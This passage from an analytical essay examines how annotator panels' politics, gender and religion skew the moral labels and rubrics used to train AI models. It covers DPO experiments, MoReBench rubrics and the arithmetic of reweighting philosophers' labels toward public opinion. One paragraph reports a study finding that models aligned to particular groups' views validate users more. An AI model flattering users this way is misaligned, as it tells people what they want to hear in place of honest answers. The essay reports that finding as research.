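Most of these gaps are between 5 and 11 points. Politics had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotypical bias, and gender had none on sensitivity, emotional awareness or helpfulness. Raters also disagreed a great deal within groups. Agreement on toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Knowing that a rater is conservative therefore does little to predict her rating of a particular response.

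Other recent studies also find small effects that vary with the task. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) concerns harmful social media posts about US elections. Across roughly 3,000 assignments, the strongest link was between raters' political ideology and whether they labeled a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27. Cramér's V measures association from 0 to 1, and its square is the share of variation explained for a yes-or-no label, so ideology explained about 7% of the variation in that label.

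For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labeled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines. Party had a statistically significant effect on how they classified a comment's subject, but not on whether they thought its author was vaccinated or expressed regret. Even on the subject, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other as much as all raters did (0.509 on a scale like the one above). A statistically significant effect of party can therefore be too small to matter much in practice.

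Earlier research also links annotators' traits to their labels, and *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarizes several of these studies. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that judgments of toxic language varied with raters' political attitudes, gender and race. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found differences by age, gender, race and education in ratings of offensiveness and politeness. But Deng and colleagues (2023) analyzed eight datasets and found that traits such as age, gender, location, income, education and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation among annotators. The evidence on gender is especially mixed. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) cites one study that found hardly any significant differences between men and women.

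By the time of these studies, many researchers no longer treated disagreement among annotators as mere noise. DICES (2023), a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, treats it as useful information. PRISM (2024) gathered feedback on chatbots from a varied group of people so that researchers could study whose preferences a model satisfies.

A panel's outlook can still matter, depending on what it is labeling. Most of these tasks concern tone, offensiveness or the content of a post, and religious and political views have little bearing on whether a chatbot's reply is emotionally aware. On abortion, however, theism and acceptance correlate at −0.65 among philosophers, so belief in God accounts for about 42% of the variation in their answers, six times as much as ideology accounted for in the election study. Gender, by contrast, accounts for under 3% of the variation in philosophers'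 views on eating meat, which is typical of the annotator studies.

Averaging a skew's effect over thousands of items would hide such differences between topics. Ali and colleagues did not include religion in their analysis, so their results can't show how much it matters even for the ratings they collected.

### Training models on one group's labels

A difference between groups matters to users only if it affects the finished model. Ali and colleagues tested for such an effect by training separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from each side. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to produce the other. They repeated each comparison on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small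 by current standards.

The group's outlook did appear in the models:

| Trained on | Instead of | Difference in the model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | Men's ratings | 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals' ratings | Conservatives' ratings | 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants' ratings | Black participants' ratings | 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

Relative to the overall effect of training, the choice of raters mattered much more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points, and the gender difference was about one-seventh of that. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only about 8 points, and the political difference was more than half of that.

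How the researchers combined the ratings could matter more than who gave them. Keeping every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 8 points more than taking a majority vote did, which is over twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

Conservatives rated the chatbot's responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. This is probably because lenient raters are satisfied with fairly cold replies, so training on their ratings does less to push the model toward warmer ones. A panel's leaning may therefore affect a model in ways that are hard to predict from the panel's average rating.

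Ali and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the trained models' responses. Its grades matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but both sets of grades depend on a standard for emotional awareness. If that standard is closer to that of liberals, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher partly because they had learned it. The experiment is good evidence that the groups' ratings produced different models, but weaker evidence that one group's model was better.

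The effects were fairly specific. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity. That is mildly reassuring for a developer who worries that a panel's verdicts on abortion will spread to unrelated topics. But the lack of a significant spillover between two rating scales is only weak evidence against spillover between two moral questions, especially when they share a principle such as bodily autonomy.

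Matching a model to a group's views can have the side effect of changing how readily it tells users what they want to hear. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts or further training to make four models match the views of particular groups, then measured how far the models validated what users said. Versions matched to Democrats validated users more than versions matched to Republicans in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was one small model, for which a different training method reversed the order. People choosing a panel for its moral views would probably not check for this effect.

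The raters in these studies were mostly lay people, so applying the results to philosophers is an inference. No experiment described here compared a model trained on philosophers' labels with an otherwise identical model trained on the public's. The basic mechanism should still work, because training responds to the labels, not their writers' qualifications. Eckman and colleagues' simulation also did not depend on who the annotators were.

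The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to philosophers' labels. On abortion, the death penalty and meat, philosophers and Americans differ by roughly 30 to 40 points, several times the gap between conservatives and liberals in the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, which suggests a larger effect on a model. But the largest models learn from far more text than any panel could write, and a few thousand labels on meat-eating might do little to change what they have already learned. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by training one copy of a model on philosophers' labels and another on lay people's labels for the same cases, then comparing their answers on new cases.

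### Verdicts compared with reasoning rubrics

The form of the labels also affects how much they reflect the panel's skew. Panelists have to take a side when they give a verdict, but with a rubric for reasoning they can agree on what a good answer should discuss even if they disagree about the conclusion. A Catholic ethicist and a secular one may give opposite verdicts on abortion, but both would probably expect an answer to consider the moral status of the fetus and the woman's claim to control her own body.

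The formula for the effect of a skew shows how much this could help. The share of theists is about 60 points lower among philosophers than among American adults, and theist and atheist philosophers differ by about 54 points on abortion. If the same gap held among the public, the religious skew would shift verdict labels by 0.6 × 54 ≈ 32 points. If theists and atheists differed by only 10 points on whether an answer must discuss the fetus's moral status, the same skew would change how often that criterion appears by 6 points. The 10-point figure is invented, but people surely differ less on what is relevant than on the verdict.

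*MoReBench* asked the experts writing its rubrics to be as neutral as possible between moral theories, and to write criteria that most good answers would meet whatever their conclusion. It also tested whether the rubrics favored one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned answer, and a second group argued for the opposite answer. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56).

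This test cannot show whether the rubrics favor secular or progressive answers. Because the researchers assigned the first group's answers at random, each group would have argued for the more secular or progressive answer about half the time. Even if every rubric gave that answer an extra ten points, both groups would have benefited equally, and their averages would still have matched. Detecting such a lean would require sorting the arguments by the outlook they express and comparing the scores. The 30 pairs of essays already exist, so this would take little extra work.

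Rubrics can also be skewed by what their writers consider relevant. About 39% of the criteria in *MoReBench* concern identifying the morally important features of a case. In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue when Alex, the strongest climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. Three of the rubric's 20 criteria, worth 6 of its 51 points, concern grant funding and professional reputations. None gives credit for considering what Alex wants or what his family would lose if he died. Academics might think of grants and reputations, while someone from a climbing family might think first of the people at home.

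Omissions like this are harder to notice than a written verdict that someone disagrees with. Suppose a man asks whether to move his mother into a nursing home. A rubric might cover her safety, her wishes and his exhaustion, but leave out the duty to care for one's parents at home, which many people would put first. An answer that discussed this duty at length would lose no points directly, but training would favor answers that used the space to address the rubric's criteria.

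*MoReBench* includes another 150 scenarios with rubrics for five Western moral theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people. A developer who used them to check whether a model can reason from different moral outlooks would not be testing its grasp of Confucian or Islamic ethics.

The instructions leave other openings for a skew:

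- **What counts as controversial:** Reviewers had to remove criteria that assume "claims that a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with". A claim that most philosophers accept and most of the public rejects could pass this test. Only 13% of philosophers call first-trimester abortion impermissible, and a reviewer might not consider that a substantial portion.
- **Definite answers:** In the 41% of scenarios where an AI must act for itself, a criterion could specify the answer that the reasoning should reach. Such a criterion is simply a verdict with a weight attached.
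- **Personal red lines:** The researchers encouraged reviewers to consider both sides of whether parents may punish their children, but let them decide whether a rubric should always oppose it. In the Pew survey, atheists were about twice as likely as other adults to call spanking wrong, so a secular panel would probably draw this line more often.
- **Certainty:** The Himalayan rubric takes off three points for claiming that one option is "universally the correct option". Someone who believes that no scientific result could ever justify risking a companion's life would lose those points just for saying so.

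Penalizing certainty may make sense for a difficult case. But if many rubrics do it, they will disadvantage outlooks with absolute prohibitions, including many religious moral codes, relative to outlooks that weigh considerations against one another.

Zhu and Lazar found that many criteria were narrower than the instructions allowed. A language model judged that 5,043 of 11,450 criteria (44%) did not apply generally to good answers, often because they demanded a particular wording or combined several points. After two models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 out of 100. Language models judged both the criteria and the answers, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, a rubric that rewards one way of making a point will favor people who argue that way, and philosophers do not argue the way most people do.

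Zhu and Lazar also asked 11 language models to write rubrics for the same cases. In 100 cases, they counted 2,542 criteria that appeared only in the philosophers' rubrics and 5,748 that appeared only in a model's. Consequences, harm and benefit made up 36% of the philosophers' unique criteria but 15% of the models'. Dignity was the subject of 4 of the philosophers' unique criteria and 50 of the models', and humiliation or shame was the subject of 4 of the philosophers' and 47 of the models'.

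These counts suggest that philosophers sometimes omit considerations of dignity and shame, which matter a great deal in cultures that prize family honor. They don't measure philosophers' skew, because they compare philosophers with language models rather than with the public. The models also wrote more unique criteria overall, and dignity and shame were rare in both sets of criteria. A better test would ask religious and secular philosophers, and lay people from several countries, to list what a good answer to the same cases should consider. The differences between their lists would show how much of the skew remains in a rubric that leaves out the verdict.

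## Calculating how much reweighting a panel would change the labels

A developer with labels from an unrepresentative panel could try to correct them by reweighting, or counting some panelists' labels more than others' so that the panel's makeup matches a chosen population. This makes sense mainly if the developer wants the labels to reflect the public's views. A developer who wants the moral truth has no obvious reason to count a philosopher's label 14 times because she believes in God.

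Reweighting by religion would cut the share of "permissible" labels on abortion from about 86% to about 55%, which is close to American opinion. Reweighting by gender would move the labels on the death penalty slightly further from American opinion. Either adjustment would also make the labels less precise.

### Weighting labels by group

When a sample doesn't match the population, pollsters often use a method called post-stratification. They divide people into groups and give everyone in a group the weight

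*w* = *P* / *S*,

where *P* is the group's share of the population and *S* is its share of the sample. Eckman and colleagues adapted this to annotation data in a method they call PAIR, which copies labels from underrepresented groups instead of attaching weights to them.

They tested it in the simulation of offensive tweets described earlier. One unbalanced dataset had six annotations per tweet from less easily offended people and three from more easily offended people, though the two types were equally common in the population. The weights were therefore 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75 for the less easily offended type and 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5 for the more easily offended type. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they multiplied both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then added one copy of each annotation from the more easily offended type.

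For offensive language, models trained on the corrected data gave probabilities about as close to the population's split as models trained on balanced data, however much the two types disagreed. For hate speech, which was rare, the correction didn't help on the test set as a whole, but it looked more promising on tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had flagged. Moral dilemmas that divide people probably have more in common with those tweets than with the clear-cut ones.

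The simulation was a favorable test because annotators differed only by type and the researchers knew each annotator's type. The researchers also copied each label just once, while a panel of philosophers would need much larger weights.

Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used correlate with the labels. The usual traits may not correlate with moral labels. For one American poll, Gallup weighted respondents by gender, age, race, education, region and a few other traits, but not by religion. A developer who weighted philosophers by the same traits would probably change the panel's labels on abortion very little. According to Adamczyk (2025), religious belief is the strongest predictor of disapproval of abortion around the world, so it is the obvious trait to use for that topic.

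### Abortion and belief in God

The following estimate is approximate because it leaves out philosophers who gave "other" answers and treats the survey's correlation of −0.65 between theism and accepting abortion as if it were based on yes-or-no answers. The survey's organizers calculated it from graded answers.

1. **Share of theists:** In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 18.93% of philosophers favored theism and 66.95% favored atheism. Theists were therefore 18.93 ÷ (18.93 + 66.95) ≈ 22% of those who chose.
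2. **Share who accept abortion:** 81.73% answered "permissible" and 13.10% "impermissible", so 81.73 ÷ (81.73 + 13.10) ≈ 86% of those who chose found abortion permissible.
3. **Gap between theists and atheists:** The formula given earlier for turning a correlation into a gap yields 0.65 × √[(0.86 × 0.14) ÷ (0.22 × 0.78)] ≈ 0.54, or 54 percentage points.
4. **Share in each group:** The two groups must average 86%. This puts theists at 0.86 − 0.78 × 0.54 ≈ 44% and atheists at 0.86 + 0.22 × 0.54 ≈ 98%.
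5. **Reweighted share:** If theists had 80% of the weight, the panel would answer "permissible" 0.80 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.98 ≈ 55% of the time.

Exact counts of how many theists accept abortion would be better than steps 3 and 4. The public file described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PhilPapers Survey 2020* doesn't include them, only the overall percentages for each question. But the survey's own site publishes counts for many pairs of answers, and we can use some of these to test the approximation.

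PhilPapers' *Free will* lists a correlation of −0.44, for graded answers, between accepting abortion and believing in free will that is incompatible with determinism. From this, the formula predicts that 53% of philosophers with this belief and 92% of the others accept abortion. The actual figures are 57% (120 of 211) and 91% (726 of 796). The formula overstates the gap by about five points because the correlation between yes-or-no answers is only −0.38. For theism and the same view of free will, the two correlations are closer, at 0.45 for graded answers and 0.43 for yes-or-no answers.

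If the correlation between theism and abortion shrinks by a similar proportion, it would be between −0.56 and −0.62. About 46% to 50% of theists would then accept abortion, and the reweighted panel would answer "permissible" 56% to 59% of the time. The exact counts for theism and abortion would be better than this estimate if a developer has them, but using them is unlikely to change the result much.

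The small share of philosophers who reject abortion also limits how much reweighting can change the label. Among philosophers with a definite view, 13.8% reject abortion. Even if all of them were theists, they would make up only about 63% of theists, so at least 37% of theists must accept it. A panel of philosophers with 80% of the weight on theists would therefore answer "permissible" about half the time or more, however strongly theism correlates with rejecting abortion.

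The 80% is roughly the share of American adults who say they believe in God. The nearest worldwide figure is the roughly 75% of people who identify with a religion, which is a looser match. Using 75% gives a "permissible" share of about 58%. Raising the proportion of theists by 10 percentage points lowers the "permissible" share by about 5.4 points, so choosing between 75% and 80% makes little difference to the estimate.

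The result is close to public opinion. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 54% of Americans with a definite view considered abortion morally acceptable. Ipsos' *Global Views on Abortion* (2022) matched the timing in the philosophers' question more closely, but asked about the law. In that survey, 44% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in the first 14 weeks and 36% did not, so 55% of those who chose either answer were in favor. The averages across 27 countries were 45% and 34%, or 57% in favor.

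The match is probably partly luck, because neither poll asked exactly what the philosophers' survey did. The international average also counts every country equally, regardless of population, and some of the samples were more urban, educated or affluent than their countries' populations. Support also depends on the stage of pregnancy, falling to 29% among Americans when Ipsos asked about the first 20 weeks. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that religion accounts for most of the gap between philosophers and the public on abortion.

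### Capital punishment and gender

The same steps work for gender and the death penalty. Of the philosophers with a definite view, 19% consider the death penalty permissible. The earlier estimates were 8% for women and 22% for men.

Women are 21% of respondents. If their answers made up half of the total weight, the panel's share of "permissible" answers on the death penalty would fall from 19% to 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 15%. In Gallup's poll, 57% of Americans with a definite view found the death penalty morally acceptable, so correcting the gender skew would widen the panel's gap with the public from 38 points to 42.

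Balancing a panel on one trait, such as gender, doesn't necessarily bring its labels closer to the public's views, because women in philosophy are not a random sample of women. They may have different politics from other women, for example, and weighting by gender would give those politics more influence. A developer may still have other reasons to want as many women as men on a panel.

Weighting by religion might bring the labels on the death penalty closer to the public's views, but it could not make them match. The correlation between theism and accepting capital punishment is too weak to appear on the survey's list of the strongest correlations, which stops at 0.35. Even if it were 0.35, a panel with 80% of the weight on theists would call executions permissible only about 38% of the time. The same calculation for eating meat gives at most about 76%, compared with the 95% of Americans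 who call it acceptable or not a moral issue. The true figures could be well below these limits or fairly close to them. By the same formula, specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, are about 25 percentage points more likely to accept each practice than other philosophers, but they may not be typical of theists in other fields.

A set of weights that works well for abortion would therefore still leave a gap of about 20 points or more on meat. A developer would have to choose weights by topic and check each result against a poll. For topics that no pollster has asked about, the developer would have no way to tell whether the weights had helped.

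### The cost in precision

Reweighted labels depend heavily on a few people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise as the reweighted ones. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

*n*ₑ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose a panel of 50 philosophers has 11 theists and 39 atheists, and the developer wants theists to have 80% of the weight. Each theist gets a weight of 0.80 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 3.64, and each atheist gets 0.20 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.26. The weights add up to 50 and their squares to about 148, so the effective sample size is 50² ÷ 148 ≈ 17. The developer would need about 148 philosophers to get the precision of 50 equally weighted labels.

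| Theists' share of the weight | Estimated "permissible" share on abortion | Effective size of a panel of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (philosophers) | 86% | 50 |
| 50% | 71% | 34 |
| 75% (world, by religious affiliation) | 58% | 19 |
| 80% (US adults) | 55% | 17 |
| 95% (an invented, very religious country) | 47% | 12 |

The formula treats everyone's answers as equally variable. Theist philosophers are much more divided on abortion than atheists, but allowing for this gives almost the same result. The reweighted 55% would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way, compared with 10 points for the original 86%. The panel's figure would move by 7 points if one theist changed her mind, but by half a point if one atheist did.

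Copying labels, as PAIR does, has the same drawback. An atheist's weight of 0.26 would round to zero copies, so the developer would first multiply all the weights by about 3.9. Each atheist's label would then appear once and each theist's 14 times. The training data would contain many theist labels, but they would still come from only 11 people, and any peculiar opinions among them would also be repeated 14 times.

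Balancing two traits at once is even harder. To give women half the total weight and theists 80%, a developer would normally want theist women to have 40% of the total weight. If gender and belief in God are unrelated among philosophers, which seems roughly true in the survey, a random panel of 50 would include about two theist women. Reweighting that panel would reduce its effective sample size to about 11. About one panel in ten would include no theist women, so the developer could not give that group any weight.

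### Voting after reweighting

If a share *p* of a large pool would answer "permissible", the majority of five random panelists gives that answer with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three panelists say "permissible". With *p* = 0.86, the total is the 98% given earlier for philosophers. If a developer drew the five from a pool with 80% theists, *p* would be 0.55 and the total about 59%. Larger panels amplify even a small majority, so with 51 panelists from the same pool, the label would be "permissible" about 76% of the time.

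Reweighting can lose its benefit if a developer keeps only the majority label. "Permissible" has most of the weight both before reweighting (86%) and after (55%), so the developer would expect the same label. Theists would need about 89% of the weight to reverse the label, or nearly all of it if the correlation is as weak as −0.56.

Reweighting would make the vote less reliable, though. In the panel of 50, the weighted majority would be "impermissible" whenever four or fewer of the 11 theists accepted abortion. If 44% of theist philosophers accept it, that would happen about 42% of the time, so the label would depend mostly on which 11 theists the developer happened to hire.

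### People the weights can't represent

Weighting theist philosophers more heavily helps only if they judge like the people they represent. On abortion, they seem to do so on average. Pew Research Center's *Views about abortion among adults who believe in God with absolute certainty* reports that, of 21,904 such believers surveyed in the United States in 2014, 42% thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 53% thought it should be illegal. Excluding those who chose neither answer, 44% favored legal abortion, the same as the estimate for theist philosophers.

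Believers vary widely around the average. Among those who told Pew Research Center that they look to religion for guidance on right and wrong, only 28% thought abortion should be legal, compared with 57% of those who look to philosophy or reason. Nearly half of believers named religion, and just 7% named philosophy or reason. Theist philosophers presumably include far more people who rely on argument, so giving them more weight could misrepresent ordinary believers on topics where the two groups differ more. Even when the verdicts match, a theist philosopher may write a rubric that rewards an argument about personal identity, while a typical churchgoer would look for what scripture says.

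Reweighting also cannot move the panel's result beyond the views of its most extreme group. If theists had all the weight, about 56% of the labels on abortion would be "impermissible". In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims consider abortion morally unacceptable, so no weighting of philosophers by belief in God could reach that figure.

Groups missing from the panel can't be weighted up, because the formula would divide by zero. *MoReBench* had no experts from Africa, China or the Middle East. A developer could avoid this by using a broader group, such as "theists", but then labels from an Anglican in Leeds might be used to represent Muslims in Jakarta.

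Weighting also requires knowing the relevant trait for each panelist. The PhilPapers survey did not record political party or religious affiliation, so nobody could use it to estimate the effect of weighting by either. Adamczyk's findings suggest also asking panelists how much religion matters to them, since people who care a lot about religion tend to disapprove of abortion much more often. Two philosophers who both believe in God can differ greatly in how much religion matters to them.

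Panelists may also misreport their traits, as Eckman and colleagues warn. They would be more tempted to do so if a company advertised specifically for theists. If 5% of atheist philosophers claimed to be theists to get the work, they would make up about 15% of the supposed theists. The reweighted share of "permissible" labels would then be about 61% instead of 55%.

### Recruitment, label distributions and disclosure

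A developer who has not yet hired a panel could recruit 40 theists and 10 atheists instead of reweighting a panel of 11 theists and 39 atheists. The expected share of "permissible" labels would still be 55%, but the margin of error would fall from 23 points to about 12 with the same number of people. Finding 40 theists should be possible, because if the survey is representative, about 1,450 of the 7,685 philosophers its organizers invited are theists.

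A developer who wants more theists on a panel would do better to recruit them from every part of philosophy than from the philosophy of religion alone. Among specialists in that field who chose a side, 78% are theists, but these specialists seem to oppose abortion more than their theism alone would predict. If they judged like other theists and atheists, about 56% of them would accept abortion, whereas the survey's correlation of −0.42 implies that only about 38% do. Recruiting all the theists from this specialty would probably produce labels stricter than the public's views.

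Recruitment can also reach people whom no weighting could represent, such as Islamic ethicists in Jakarta. But it can't make philosophers' views match the public's on topics like eating meat, which even theist philosophers object to more often than the public does. If the aim is only to match public opinion, surveying the public would be cheaper and more accurate. The developer could still ask ethicists to write the rubrics.

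Keeping the full distribution of labels takes almost no effort and can be done with any panel. The table uses the Manhattan distance introduced earlier, which adds up the gaps between two sets of shares. Lower numbers mean closer agreement with American opinion in Gallup's poll (54% for abortion and 57% for the death penalty).

| Labels used | Abortion "permissible" | Distance from the public | Death penalty "permissible" | Distance from the public |
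|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 100% | 0.92 | 0% | 1.14 |
| All labels, unweighted | 86% | 0.64 | 19% | 0.76 |
| All labels, half the weight on women | 83–89% | 0.58–0.70 | 15% | 0.84 |
| All labels, 80% of the weight on theists | 55% | 0.02 | At most 38% | At least 0.38 |

On both topics, keeping all the labels removes about a third of the distance between the majority label and public opinion. It also makes reweighting worthwhile, since a majority vote gives the same label at 55% as at 86%. But a distribution can only include views that someone on the panel holds, and the share each view gets depends on whom the developer hired.

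If a dataset's creators publish how each group on the panel answered each case, other people can correct the labels for the panel's skew. For example, if they reported that 44% of theists and 98% of atheists on the panel accepted abortion, a company in Brazil and another in Sweden could each reweight those figures to match its own users. Reporting only that 22% of the panel were theists would reveal the skew but wouldn't let anyone adjust for it.

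Eckman and colleagues recommend collecting annotators' traits but warn that releasing them can raise confidentiality concerns. The risk is greatest for the groups whose labels matter most. If a panel had only two theists and the published results showed that both opposed abortion, anyone who knew who they were would know their answers. A developer could report results only for groups above a minimum size, which would be another reason to recruit more than one or two people from each group.
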